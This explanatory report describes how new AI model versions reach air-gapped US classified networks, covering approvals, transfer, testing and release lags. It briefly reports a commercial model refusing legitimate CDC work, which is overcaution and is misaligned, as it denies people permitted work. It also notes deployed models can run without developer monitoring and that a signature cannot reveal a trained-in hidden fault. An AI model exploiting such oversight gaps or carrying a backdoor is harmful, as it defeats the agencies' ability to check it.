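# How AI model updates reach air-gapped government networks, and who controls them

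## Isolated government networks and the AI models on them

An isolated, or "air-gapped", network is a government computer network with no connection to the internet. People who work on the classified ones call them the "high side". US defense and intelligence agencies do much of their classified work on such networks, and since 2024 some have run large language models there, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that make the models release new versions to the public every few months, but an isolated network keeps running the old version until someone carries the new one in and a government official approves it.

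Little is publicly known about these systems, and the sources vary in reliability. Company announcements and Pentagon press releases show what someone planned or wanted to sell. Reporters have added detail, often from officials with a stake in the story. The most reliable material comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, brought against the Pentagon in 2026, because each side could contest the other's claims.

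### Classification and Impact Levels

According to DW, the US government sorts sensitive information into three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. Some top secret material is also Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is limited to people cleared for a particular source or program.

The Pentagon has a separate scale for cloud computing, in which an agency rents storage and processing on machines that a provider runs. Its Impact Levels (IL) grade a cloud service by the sensitivity of the data on it and the harm a breach would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which approves cloud services for the Pentagon, defines the levels in its rulebook, the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025).

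| Level | Data it may hold | Usual connection for Pentagon users |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data, and unclassified data whose exposure would do limited harm | Internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet, the unclassified military network |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet, the secret military network |

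Isolation begins at IL6. IL5 services connect through NIPRNet, which has gateways to the internet. At IL6, DISA requires the provider to dedicate the whole infrastructure to the classified service and keep it separate from its other systems. DISA also expects that infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial product. The copy falls behind the original unless someone repeats each change on the classified side.

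IL5 is an unclassified level, though it is easy to mistake for a classified one. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, offers ChatGPT and Grok at IL5 and has more than 1.7 million users. That user count is almost no evidence of AI use on isolated networks, though the department wants to extend the platform to them.

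"IL7" is not one of DISA's levels. For anything above secret, the rulebook refers readers to the intelligence community's cloud services. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". Outsiders therefore cannot check a company's announcement of a model for IL7 against DISA's published levels.

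A commercial cloud service normally needs two approvals before an agency can put classified data on it. DISA first grants a provisional authorization, meaning its assessors consider the service secure enough for data at a given level. An official on the agency's side then weighs the risk to the agency's data and accepts it by signing an authorization to operate, unless a department-wide one already exists. The provisional authorization covers one service, not the company behind it, and a software product that runs on another company's approved cloud still needs its own. When a vendor advertises "IL6 accreditation", at least one of its services has a provisional authorization, but an agency may or may not have authorized its use.

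### What "air-gapped" covers

Vendors and officials use the word for arrangements that differ a good deal in who owns the machine and how many people share it.

The largest kind of isolated network is a cloud region cut off from the internet, made up of data centers that a commercial provider runs only for government customers. Microsoft's Azure Government Top Secret is one. Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-4 to it in May 2024, and the company's Bill Chappell described the deployment to reporters as a private instance "isolated from the rest of the world". People on the Pentagon's classified network would reach the model through that cloud, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024). The air gap surrounds the whole network, and many users inside it may share one model. If Microsoft loads a new version there, it can in principle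 offer it to every agency on the cloud at once.

The government itself owns Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that it had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year and was running OpenAI's o3 on it. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the two sister laboratories, share the machine. A new version of the model has to reach that one computer.

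Some portable devices carry their own models. BigBear.ai, a Virginia contractor, announced one in July 2026 for work up to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information. According to ExecutiveBiz, operators can use cloud models when connected and the device's own models when cut off from every outside network. A device used offline is isolated in the strictest sense. Ten devices in the field could hold ten different versions, each dating from that device's last servicing. The evidence is a vendor's product announcement, which describes the device as available now but doesn't show that any military unit depends on it.

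### Weights and the serving system

A language model in use has two parts, the weights and the serving system, which are often confused in discussions of "updating" a model. The weights are files containing the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without anyone's permission. The serving system turns the weights into a usable service. It includes the software that feeds in each request and produces the answer, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), filters that screen requests or answers, and logs.

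Changes to the serving system, such as a stricter filter or a reworded system prompt, can alter what users get without changing the model's weights. Changing the weights takes more work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026) recorded that Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and must instead train a new model, which completely replaces the old one. The court also found that a model, once in place, does not degrade or change on its own.

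The same order shows which safeguards are in each of the two parts. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human intentions, and the results of that training are in the weights, so they remain when the model is moved onto a classified network. The commercial version of Claude also has safeguards in its serving system that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security agencies, has a more limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic's usage policy is a contract term outside both parts, and the company has no technical means of enforcing it on the Pentagon's systems.

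### Developer, host, integrator and agency

Up to four parties are involved in getting a model from training to the official who uses it. The developer trains the model. The host, a cloud company or a laboratory, runs the machines. The integrator builds the model into a product, and the agency uses that product.

Claude's first route into classified work involved a developer, a cloud provider, an integrator and government agencies. In November 2024 Anthropic, the developer, and Palantir, a data-analysis contractor acting as the integrator, announced that US defense and intelligence agencies, including the Pentagon, could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform. Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplied the cloud and SageMaker, its service for running machine-learning models. An analyst works in Palantir's product, which sends the request to Claude on the AWS-supported machines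 and shows the analyst the answer. No part of the exchange goes through Anthropic.

In practice, these roles can overlap or be divided differently. The companies described the IL6 environment as Palantir's own, "supported by AWS", which makes Palantir partly a host. Los Alamos National Laboratory is both host and user. BigBear.ai plans to license only its platform and let agencies buy models under their own agreements, so the integrator would not be involved in buying the model but would still be in charge of the product. When a company claims to have "deployed" a model on a classified network, it helps to ask which of these roles it filled.

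The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role in deployment is limited to providing the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test each new model before anyone approves it for operational use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests. These findings rest on evidence that Anthropic submitted, and they helped its case, but the government did not rebut them. They also cover only one developer, and Vincent (2026) notes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that suppliers and deployment methods differ from one Pentagon workspace to another.

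### The contrast with a commercial service

On an ordinary commercial service, customers send requests over the internet to machines that the developer runs or rents. The developer can move everyone to new weights in an afternoon, reword the system prompt, or loosen a filter that blocks too much. It can then monitor the effects through telemetry, the usage and error data that the service sends back. If the new version performs badly, the developer can switch back within hours, and most customers won't notice.

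Update control here means the powers to propose, approve, install, refuse, reverse and retire a model version, and to change its settings. Normally one company holds all of these powers, but on an isolated network they are split among different parties, and telemetry does not leave the network. The California court found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down its model after deployment. Anthropic also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. It can train and offer a better version, but it depends on others to exercise the remaining powers.

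### First deployments, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft brought GPT-4 to Azure Government Top Secret in May 2024 after about 18 months of work. The model was in place, but Nextgov/FCW noted that defense officials still had to sign off before it could go live in classified systems. The announcement therefore didn't establish that any agency was using it.

That gap may explain a disagreement about which model was first. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, from February 2026, calls Claude "by public accounts" the first large language model to operate inside classified systems, through Palantir in late 2024. GPT-4 was available half a year earlier, but there is better public evidence of Claude's use. The companies described Claude as already accessible in Palantir's platform that November, and the California court later found that intelligence and defense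 agencies had used it since 2024.

The Claude Gov models followed. Anthropic announced them in June 2025 in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), which described them as already in use at the highest level of US national security and less likely to refuse work with classified material. In Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), an unnamed person familiar with the product said the models were in top secret environments. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists among the undisputed facts that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025, about three months before the public announcement.

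Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) dates OpenAI's promise to put a reasoning model on Venado, at Los Alamos, to 30 January 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* names Microsoft as the company's partner and describes the model only as "o1 or another o-series model". The laboratory announced the working system on 28 August 2025, and by then the model was o3.

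The largest announcement so far dates from 1 May 2026. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon), listed eight companies that would bring AI to its IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. OpenAI, Google and Reflection, a startup that makes open models, are developers, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described Microsoft and AWS as infrastructure companies, so the list does not amount to eight new models. The work was also unfinished. The department said the companies "will provide resources to deploy", and a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were still settling their contracts. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reported that it was unclear when the models would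 become available.

According to Scientific American, the tools of OpenAI, Google and xAI were not yet running inside the military's classified networks in February. Some had reached military users by September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that users of Maven, the Palantir system that organizes much of the Pentagon's intelligence, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so his ranking of the products deserves some caution. Still, his remarks, which Vincent reported, are decent evidence that ChatGPT and Grok were both in service on Maven, though he gave no version numbers.

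The Pentagon was phasing out Claude by then, having designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use. In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*) that the department had stopped using the company's products. La Nación's *Es oficial* relayed a BBC report in which people familiar with the matter said Claude had still been in use in Maven the week before.

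## How a new model version gets into an isolated network

Emil Michael's remarks in September 2026 indicate that newer versions of ChatGPT had reached Maven, but he did not explain how they got there, so outsiders have to reconstruct the route. The California court order covers the testing of Claude models in some detail. The best public sources on packaging and transfer are manuals and rules about software or data in general, so applying them to a language model is an inference.

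| Step | Who acts | What can stop it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release and government-specific training | Developer | The developer holds the version back, or no agency wants it | Court order and press reports on Claude |
| Packaging and signing | Developer and host | A signature check fails, or the platform needs a patch first | Inferred from a manual for general software |
| Transfer across the boundary | Host or agency staff | The equipment lacks approval, or a filter rejects the files | Inferred from rules for all data |
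| Installation | Host | The site has too little hardware, or an upgrade fails | Partly documented for Google's Gemini |
| Security testing and mission evaluation | Host, main contractor and agency | The model fails a test or does worse than the current version | Court order on Claude |
| Authorization | Agency official | The official refuses | Court order, with details inferred from general rules |
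| Switch of users | Integrator and agency | Products still depend on the old model | Officials' remarks, partly inferred |

Real deployments may not follow this order exactly. For instance, a host could run some of its tests on an unclassified copy and carry the model across only if it passes.

### Release and government-specific training

The court found that a new Claude model replaces the old one entirely, so even a small improvement arrives as a full set of weights. This makes later steps such as testing harder. Testers of an ordinary software patch can concentrate on the files that changed, but training can change every weight in a model, and a version that writes better code may also summarize intelligence reports differently. Good test results for the old version are therefore weak evidence about the new one.

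Some developers do extra training for government users, because a commercial model may refuse legitimate government work. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The CDC's system was unrelated to classified networks. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to resolve the problem, but it is unclear whether they changed the model's weights or only its settings.

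Nextgov/FCW reported that Anthropic developed its Claude Gov models using feedback from government customers. If the company starts each of them from a commercial model, it has to repeat the extra training for every new version it offers agencies. That would delay each version before it reaches the isolated network, by an amount outsiders can't measure.

A developer may also need a security clearance for its facilities. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The clearance belongs to the company rather than to a model, so the vetting delays a new supplier's first model much more than an established supplier's next version.

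### Packaging and signing

Recipients of a new version need to know that the files are genuine and complete. Google's manuals give the clearest public account of how to check this on a disconnected system. Google Distributed Cloud is a form of Google's cloud that customers run on their own premises, and Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes a variant that needs no connection to Google. Google made its Gemini models generally available on that variant on 27 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

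Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* covers a smaller appliance in the same family. It deals with system software, so applying it to model updates is an inference. The procedure depends on digital signatures. The maker computes a short fingerprint of a file and signs the fingerprint with a private key that no one else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file came from the maker and has not changed since.

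The operator downloads a script and its signature on a laptop with an internet connection. If the signature is valid, the script runs and fetches the update package. The package contains an installer image, the compressed software and a list of the software's components, each with its own signature. The operator copies everything to a USB drive and carries it to a machine inside the air-gapped environment. There the operator checks the script's signature again with the same public key, unpacks the files and confirms the version number.

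The second check detects a script that was altered in transit, unless someone also replaced the public key on the drive, so the receiving side should get the key from a source it already trusts. A signature also doesn't show how a model behaves. It would still be valid if a developer had trained a hidden fault into the model, deliberately or not, which is why the Pentagon could raise the possibility of tampered updates in court.

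A new model version may require customers to bring in more than its weights. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.14.12 hotfixes* lists a patch that added billing and metering entries required for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Customers had to bring in this platform patch to support the model, even though the entries don't affect what it can do.

Packaging may take weeks. Google Cloud (2026) released version 1.15.2 of its air-gapped platform on 26 January with an operating system image numbered 20251210. If that number is a date, the image was 47 days old when customers could first download it. This is only a hint about models, which Google may package faster or slower than operating systems.

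### Crossing the boundary

A "cross-domain solution" is equipment that moves data between networks of different security levels. Bachicha, who leads this work at Sandia National Laboratories, describes two common methods in a set of slides. One uses a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. The other is "sneakernet", where a person carries the data on a drive or disk.

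A National Security Agency (NSA) office sets the standards for this equipment. Its "Raise the Bar" strategy applies to every cross-domain solution that protects classified US government information, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. One of the main requirements, according to Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution FAQ*, is that data going to or from a high-threat network, such as the internet or an unclassified government network, must pass through a one-way mechanism enforced by hardware. A product that passes laboratory testing can join a "Baseline List" for defense and intelligence use. Owl sells data diodes, so it benefits from the one-way requirement, but CSIAC (2024), a Pentagon-sponsored information center, lists technical requirements for one-way taps and diodes among the NSA's own documents.

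A data diode complicates a large transfer because it lets data travel in only one direction. The receiving computer can't report missing pieces so that the sender can transmit them again, as it would on an ordinary network. Instead, the sender can add extra data from which the receiver rebuilds lost pieces, or send the whole file more than once. Someone on the receiving side then compares the file's fingerprint with the original's.

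Most equipment of this kind also inspects what passes through it. In Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity*, John Meyer of the contractor Arcfield compares a cross-domain solution to a tollgate that an agency can close quickly if an incoming document contains malware. The same report describes a memo requiring defense and intelligence agencies to inventory any such equipment they have.

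Model weights are hard to inspect. A filter can check the file format and scan the software that comes with the model. Some weight formats can carry executable code, so an agency can require one that holds only numbers. But an inspector cannot read a trillion numbers and predict how the model will respond to a given prompt. Checks at the network boundary can stop ordinary malware, but the model's behavior has to be assessed through testing. Public sources do not show how US agencies inspect weights in practice.

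### How long one terabyte takes

A simple calculation suggests that bandwidth is not the reason isolated networks lag behind. Suppose a new model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and stores each in one byte. The weights then take up one terabyte (1 TB), or 8 trillion bits.

| Speed of the link | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | about 13 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | about 2.2 hours |
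| 100 Mbit/s | about 22 hours |

The times double at two bytes per parameter. Moving the files on a hand-carried drive is also quick. At 500 megabytes a second, writing them takes about 33 minutes and reading them back takes another 33.

The speeds in the table are plausible for this kind of equipment. In a checklist for buyers from about 2020, the vendor Forcepoint advertised a transfer rate of 9 GB per second, which would move the terabyte in less than two minutes. Vendors sometimes write gigabytes when they mean gigabits, and at 9 gigabits per second the transfer would take about 15 minutes. The advertised rate is a sales claim, and an agency's own link may be much slower.

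Bandwidth alone would cause a two-week delay only if the link ran at about 6.6 Mbit/s, which is slower than many home internet connections. Sending the file several times or scanning it for malware could stretch the transfer to a day or two. Delays of weeks or months must come mostly from the work before and after the transfer.

### Installation

Once the files are inside, the host loads them onto accelerators, the specialized chips that run the model, but it may not have enough. Google Cloud offered servers with Nvidia's H100 chips for its air-gapped platform and described them as suitable for models of up to 100 billion parameters. The model in the example is ten times that size. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 chips, and users' requests take up more memory. To keep the old version running during the changeover, the host needs enough memory for both versions.

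A commercial provider can move a large model to another data center when one is full, but the operator of a small isolated site may have to buy machines, get them approved and install them. When Shirodkar, who heads Google Distributed Cloud, announced that Gemini would run on customers' premises, he said Google had worked with Nvidia to bring the models to Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems. A customer with older servers might therefore have to replace them before it could use a new model.

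On Google's appliance, the upgrade is one command, but an administrator must first request seven separate access roles. The command checks the upgrade machine and the storage, then copies the files into a private registry inside the appliance. It then upgrades the management software, services, operating systems, network switch and storage, one at a time and in that order. Google Cloud's *Modify system artifacts* adds that changing anything in that registry by hand requires a privileged mode called diagnostic access. Someone inside therefore needs the right permissions, which the vendor can't grant from outside.

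Upgrades can also go wrong. The patch that prepared Google's platform for Gemini 2.5 Flash also fixed a fault that could make a machine lose the passphrase to its encrypted disk during an upgrade. The machine then could not restart, and staff had to set it up again by hand.

For the connected version of Google's platform, by contrast, a Google technician visits to install the Gemini software, and the company uses remote attestation to check that the machines hosting the model are running the expected software, according to Google Cloud. A technician with the right clearance can also visit an air-gapped site, but the site has no live connection for Google's remote check, so the host or the agency has to do the checking.

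### Testing by host and agency

The court found that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before anyone approves it, and this finding is the best public evidence about this stage. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behavior with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic's role is to respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

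This account comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The government used his description of the testing in its argument for summary judgment, so both sides relied on it. The judge treated the declaration as background and wrote that her conclusion did not depend on it. Anthropic also told a federal appeals court in Washington that the Pentagon can test models before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

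The order is not entirely consistent about who does the testing. One passage names outside cloud providers and the Pentagon, and a later footnote names the Pentagon and its prime contractors. Some of these companies could be the same, since a cloud provider can also be a prime contractor. The order does not specify how long the tests take or whether a Claude version has ever failed them.

Security testers and mission evaluators look for different problems. A security tester might try to make the model reveal data that the user is not allowed to see, or look for weak points in the software around it. A mission evaluator checks whether the model is good enough at the agency's work. A new version could pass every security test but be worse than the old one at translating intercepted messages, and the agency might then prefer to keep the old one.

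Mission evaluation can take weeks, whereas the terabyte in the earlier example crossed the boundary in minutes. Suppose the old version answers 90% of an agency's test prompts correctly and the new one 92%. With 200 prompts for each model, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone can shift it, is about 2.9 percentage points, so the two-point improvement could easily be luck. The evaluators would need about 1,600 prompts per model before the difference was twice its standard error. If a cleared specialist spends five minutes grading each answer, the 3,200 answers take about 267 hours, or nearly seven weeks of work for one person. Six specialists could finish in a little over a week. Automatic grading or a paired comparison, in which both models answer the same prompts, would reduce the work.

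Approval can be slow even without an air gap. ChatGPT joined the unclassified GenAI.mil platform after "months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials announced in December 2025 that both ChatGPT and Grok would soon be on the platform, and that they arrived on 31 August 2026. Contract talks may account for part of that wait, but none of it was spent moving the models into an isolated network.

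### Authorization and the switch of users

After the tests, an official decides whether the new version may go into use. The general rules are in SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog of security controls for federal systems. Its control on configuration change requires an agency to review each proposed change to a controlled system, consider the effect on security, approve or reject the change, and keep a record. Its control on flaw remediation requires staff to test a fix for side effects before installing it, so even an urgent fix normally goes through some testing. The agency sets its own deadline for installing security updates.

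NIST wrote these controls for information systems in general, so an official could treat new weights either as a routine change to a service that already has an authorization to operate or as a change big enough to require a new authorization. DISA's provisional authorization doesn't resolve this, because it covers only the cloud service. It is not publicly known how the Pentagon usually treats a new model version, but the choice could change the time an update takes by weeks.

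An official can also refuse for reasons unrelated to the tests. On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorize a Claude model. As far as is known, the request did not involve an isolated network, but an official responsible for a classified network has the same power to refuse.

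Once authorization makes a new version available, someone still has to move users to it. The integrator may have written prompts for the old model, or software that requires answers in a certain format. Even a more capable model can break such a product by answering differently, so the integrator has to retest the product with the new model and fix whatever no longer works.

The Pentagon's move away from Claude shows that different users of the same network can be on different models for months. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers' models, Vincent reported. The work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved months earlier. This was a change of supplier ordered from the top, so it is a poor guide to how long a routine version change takes.

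A new model may also arrive with fewer features than its commercial counterpart, a gap that comparing version numbers alone would miss. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil started with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, and the department planned to add other features over time. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no way to connect other software to the models or to build agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. That is one person's estimate, and it concerns an unclassified platform.

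### Training on classified data

So far, the extra training for government has taken place before the model enters the isolated network, but the Pentagon has considered doing some of it inside. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relayed a report by MIT Technology Review, which cited a US defense official. Models on classified networks could already process secret documents that users gave them, but were not trained on them. Under the plan, AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

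The training would happen in data centers accredited for classified work, where the Pentagon would combine a copy of a model with the data. The department would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The official said the Pentagon would first test the approach on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* gave a similar account but also relied on MIT Technology Review, so the only public evidence for the plan is one article citing one official. It is unclear whether the trial has begun or whether the plan is still active.

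If the Pentagon goes ahead with the plan, the trained model will probably have to stay inside the classified network. Language models can memorize parts of their training data and repeat them when given the right prompt. Testing thousands of prompts without finding a secret doesn't prove that the weights contain none. A reviewer can read a document line by line and remove what is secret before it leaves a classified network, but nobody can do that with a trillion weights. The safe course is to treat the weights as being as secret as the training data. This conclusion is based on how classification works in general, and the reports on the plan do not discuss it.

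The developer therefore could not take the trained weights back and build its next public version on them. That version would lack anything the old one had learned from classified data, so the Pentagon would have to repeat the training on the new weights. It could reuse the datasets and training scripts, so the second round should go faster than the first, but the evaluators would have to start again with the new model.

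Repeating the training also takes much more hardware than running the model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weights and other values used in training. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 TB, the memory of 200 H100 chips, while the finished model fits on 13. Another method needs less hardware because it trains only a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. But an adapter works only with the weights it was trained for, so each new base version needs a new one.

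Clearance for secret material doesn't entitle an official to see all of it. A model trained on a restricted program's reports might repeat them to a user who has no access to that program. The Pentagon could keep separate models for separate groups, but then it would have to redo the training for each group whenever a new base version arrived.

Retrieval avoids much of this. The documents stay in a separate store, and when a user asks a question, the system fetches the relevant ones for the model to read. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* cites Brian Raymond, the head of Unstructured, a company in this business, as saying that analysts can then retrieve only the data their job allows. The model may use the documents less skillfully than one trained on them, but the store stays in place when the host replaces the model, so the new version can read from it on its first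 day.

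## How far isolated versions trail public releases

Copying a model onto an isolated network takes hours, but new versions have arrived much later than their public release. Only seven cases have public dates, and in those the delay ranged from five weeks to fourteen months. Most of the dates come from companies announcing their own products, and these companies may use "available" to mean installed, authorized or open to customers.

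### Release lag, version age and capability gap

Release lag is the number of days between a version's public release and its availability on a given isolated network. Version age is the number of days since the public release of the version in use, so it keeps growing after that version becomes available, until a newer one replaces it.

Release lag and version age can differ widely. Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-5.2 available on its classified clouds on 15 January 2026, 35 days after the model's public release (*Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret*, 2026). If those clouds had received nothing newer by 7 October 2026, the release lag would still be 35 days, but the version age would be 300 days.

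Neither number measures the capability gap, which is how far the version in use falls short of the best public model. That gap depends on how quickly public models improve, so a model can fall well behind in three months or still be close to the best after twelve.

Isolated versions can also lack features that public versions have, as ChatGPT on GenAI.mil does. In January 2025 AWS opened Bedrock, its service for using models from several developers, on its Top Secret cloud. Customers got Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not Knowledge Bases, which connects a model to an organization's documents, or Agents, which lets a model carry out tasks in several steps. AWS left both tools for later releases. At launch, an analyst could ask Claude to summarize a report but could not use Knowledge Bases to search an agency's archive.

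### The dated cases

The start dates below are when developers publicly released the models, and the end dates come mostly from hosts. Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'* covered the GPT-4 announcement, and AWS News' *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AWS Top Secret* (2025) dates the Bedrock launch. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announces an authorization and names GPT-4o, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) names the first Claude model in its Secret-East region. The other dates come from the Los Alamos and Palantir announcements.

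| Version | Isolated network | Public release | Date on the network | Days | What the later date marks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Azure Government Top Secret | 14 Mar 2023 | 7 May 2024 | 420 | Announcement, with officials' approval still to come | Defense One |
| Claude 3.5 | Palantir's IL6 environment | 20 Jun 2024 | 7 Nov 2024 | At most 140 | Announcement of a model already accessible | Anthropic and Palantir |
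| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AWS Top Secret | 22 Oct 2024 | 13 Jan 2025 | 83 | General availability, with authority to operate | AWS |
| GPT-4o | Azure Government Top Secret | 13 May 2024 | 16 Jan 2025 | 248 | Announcement that the service had its authorization | Microsoft |
| o3 | Venado, at Los Alamos | 16 Apr 2025 | 28 Aug 2025 | At most 134 | Announcement of a model already running | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
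| Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 | AWS Secret-East | 29 Sep 2025 | 22 Nov 2025 | 54 | Open to customers | AWS |
| GPT-5.2 | Azure Government Secret and Top Secret | 11 Dec 2025 | 15 Jan 2026 | 35 | "Available" | Microsoft |

GPT-4's 420-day lag is measured to the day Microsoft announced the model, when defense officials still had to approve it. Microsoft did not report an authorization to operate for Azure OpenAI Service, the product through which customers reach OpenAI's models, until January 2025. The authorization followed Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' rule for approving computer systems. GPT-4's lag was 674 days if measured to that report. An individual agency may have approved the model sooner, and by January the service also offered GPT-4o.

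Announcements can also come late. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) disclosed that DISA had authorized the service at IL6 in early February, about ten weeks earlier. Using the announcement date as the authorization date would overstate the lag by those ten weeks.

The figure for AWS's Top Secret cloud is the most reliable, because AWS reported both general availability and an authority to operate. Even so, it depends on the exact model version. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgraded model under the same name that October. AWS installed the upgrade, so the lag is 83 days, but it would be 207 days if counted from the original release.

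Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 is a government version, so its 54-day lag starts at the release of the commercial Sonnet 4.5 and includes any extra training Anthropic did. Microsoft did not say whether GPT-5.2 needed a separate authorization. The service had held authorizations at both levels for nearly a year, so Microsoft may have added the model under those. If so, GPT-5.2 did not have to wait for a new authorization, whereas GPT-4 did.

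The available sources give dates for the arrival of Google's Gemini but not its version number, so its release lag is unknown. Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini* reported that Google planned to offer Gemini for secret and top secret work in early 2025. The platform it runs on, Google Distributed Cloud, received its IL6 authorization on 28 May 2025, according to Google Cloud, and Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version on 27 August. If "early 2025" meant the first quarter, Google was about five months late. The air-gapped version was still ahead of the connected one, where Gemini was only in preview that day, SiliconANGLE reported. WWT's *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on premises*, which reprints Google's announcement, describes the air-gapped platform as authorized for Secret and Top Secret missions and says Gemini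 is available on it, but this doesn't establish that any agency had approved Gemini for such work.

GPT-5.2 appears to be the latest version with a published arrival date on a classified network. Newer versions have probably followed, given Emil Michael's remarks about ChatGPT on Maven. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists no model versions or start dates for the May 2026 agreements.

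The typical lag is probably longer than the table's recent rows suggest, because companies tend to announce their fast cases. Microsoft wrote of an "accelerated release timeline" for GPT-5.2, but a host that needed eight months would have little reason to publish the figure. The table also leaves out versions that never reached a classified network, since they have no arrival date.

Some of the older rows have the opposite problem, because they include the one-time work of setting up a service. Microsoft's 18 months of work on the GPT-4 deployment began before GPT-4 was public, and both AWS rows date from Bedrock's first day on the network in question. The fairest comparison over time is between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, since Microsoft hosted both on its Top Secret cloud and announced both as available. The lag fell from 420 days to 35, though outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from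 faster work and how much from already having the service in place.

### Delays without an air gap

ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, 203 days after OpenAI announced the project, although there was no air gap to cross. OpenAI made the announcement in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) on 9 February 2026. In June, an OpenAI manager, Mohammed Husain, told a conference that the company would go live "extremely soon", and *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July* (Edwards, 2026) gave July as the planned month. ChatGPT launched on the platform on 31 August.

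Tucker reported that security testing took months of that time. A former defense official said that preparing a model for GenAI.mil requires tests involving both DISA and the NSA, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). ChatGPT was its supplier's first product on the platform, so the next version may get through testing much faster.

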